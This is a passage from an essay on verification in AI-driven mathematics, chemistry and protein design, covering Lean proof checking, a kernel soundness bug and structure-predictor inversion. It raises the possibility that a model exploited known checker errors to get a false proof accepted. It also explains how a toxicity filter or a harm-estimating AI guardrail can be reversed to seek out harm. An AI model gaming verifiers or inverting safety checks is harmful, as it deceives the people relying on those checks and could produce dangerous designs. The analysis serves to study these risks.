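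*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is at least as hard as solving every problem in NP. The proof comes with a version in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that apparently nobody had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Human reviewers could hardly have vouched for such a paper in a day, but a proof checker can check a Lean proof even when people can't follow the paper.

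OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't easily tell how much Lean guided the search and how much it only certified what the model had found. The certificates seem to matter, since none of the three papers that OpenAI soon withdrew because of a sign error had a Lean version.

An even larger example followed in November, when Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line a second would take about 200 days without a break.

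### What people still have to check

Nobody has to read all those lines to trust the theorem, but someone must check that its formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless, since no valid proof of a false statement can exist. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is worse. If a slip required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

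This check is much harder for some proofs than for others. OpenAI's model also proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition of the main function. An expert can check that quickly. The company Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, there is no known case of anyone claiming to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

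Among 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that proved something else and didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader could have mistaken the presence of Lean code for a guarantee that the main theorem had been proved.

Even a correct formal proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds if its formal statement is right. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical language is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt. This result covers arbitrarily difficult texts, so it is weak evidence about whether an expert can check nine lines.

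The kernel may also contain errors. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. Anyone who exploited this could prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example.

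The disproof had also passed an older version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of a different error. Two unrelated errors would rarely let the same false proof through by chance, but this proof combined them. Kumar believes the timing was coincidental, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's error. A third checker shared the official kernel's error because its developer had copied that part of the design. As with votes among language-model judges, adding checkers helps much less if they share errors.

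*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that came with Lean by October. Claude models wrote one of them and, under heavy human supervision, proved that its checking rules can't lead to a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. An error in the software that compiles and runs this kernel could still let a false proof through, so Lean's developers also provide a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to share such an error. These measures make Lean much less likely to accept a false proof, but people still have to check what the theorem states.

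### A toxicity filter with its sign reversed

In chemistry, a verifier's accuracy can make it dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for designing medicines in which a generator proposed molecules and a learned predictor helped screen out toxic ones by lowering their scores. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score instead. Within hours, the system had produced thousands of designs that it rated as highly toxic.

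A system that filters out certain molecules can therefore differ from one that generates them only in the sign applied to the predictor's score. Both use the same ranking, but the filter discards the molecules at one end and the generator searches for them. A more accurate predictor improves both. The predictor couldn't propose molecules by itself, but the company already had a generator for its ordinary work, so the conversion took little extra effort.

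The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. A search for high scores favours molecules whose toxicity the predictor overrates, so some of the designs may have been harmless or impossible to make. But others matched known dangerous substances that were not in the predictor's training data. The case is therefore good evidence that reversing a filter can produce harmful designs, but it doesn't establish how many of these designs would have been harmful.

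The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, which estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, could be reversed in the same way. Someone who controlled the scaffold could carry out the actions with the highest estimates instead of blocking them. Developers would have to prevent this by controlling who can use the predictor and who can change the scaffold.

### Proteins designed with a structure predictor

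In protein design, laboratory tests have shown how often high-scoring designs fail. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 standard kinds, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. Structure predictors such as AlphaFold take a sequence and predict its shape. Designers want to find a sequence that folds into a given shape, but a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. One solution is to invert the predictor, using a program that starts with a random sequence and keeps the changes that make the predicted shape more definite or closer to a desired one.

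*De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues, 2021) used this method with an earlier predictor. The score was the KL divergence between the predicted distances within the protein and the average for all proteins, so it rewarded definite predictions. The researchers produced 129 of the designs in bacteria, and only 27 (21%) behaved as the predictions implied in the first laboratory tests. They determined the detailed structures of three, which closely matched the predicted shapes.

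Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* that designs made by inverting AlphaFold scored well but mostly failed to dissolve when bacteria produced them. A likely reason is that AlphaFold was trained on proteins whose structures scientists could determine. Nearly all of these fold properly, so the training data included few sequences that don't.

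The researchers repaired the designs by keeping the predicted shapes and replacing the sequences. They used ProteinMPNN, a network that was trained on known proteins to generate a sequence for a given shape and was not used in the original search. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 73 were soluble and 50 also formed the intended single or multi-part structure. This suggests that many of the shapes were sound and that the search had mainly exploited AlphaFold's errors about sequences.

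Later methods mostly aim to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, started from a structure predictor's weights and trained the network to turn random noise into protein shapes. They paired it with ProteinMPNN, and 19% of the designs they tested against five targets bound their target.

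*One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that returns to inverting AlphaFold but adds safeguards. A version of ProteinMPNN rewrites the parts of the sequence that don't touch the target, and a version of AlphaFold that wasn't used in the search checks the result. Success rates ranged from 10% to 100% across targets and averaged about 46%. BindCraft also differs from the earlier systems in other ways, so these rates don't show how much each safeguard contributed.

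The rates are also hard to compare because researchers choose different targets and set different standards for binding. Even a good average can hide many targets for which no design worked. In 2025, the company Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of its newly designed antibodies bound their targets. It tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found a binder for only half of the targets. If every design had the same independent chance of binding, 20 designs would include at least one binder for 97% of targets.
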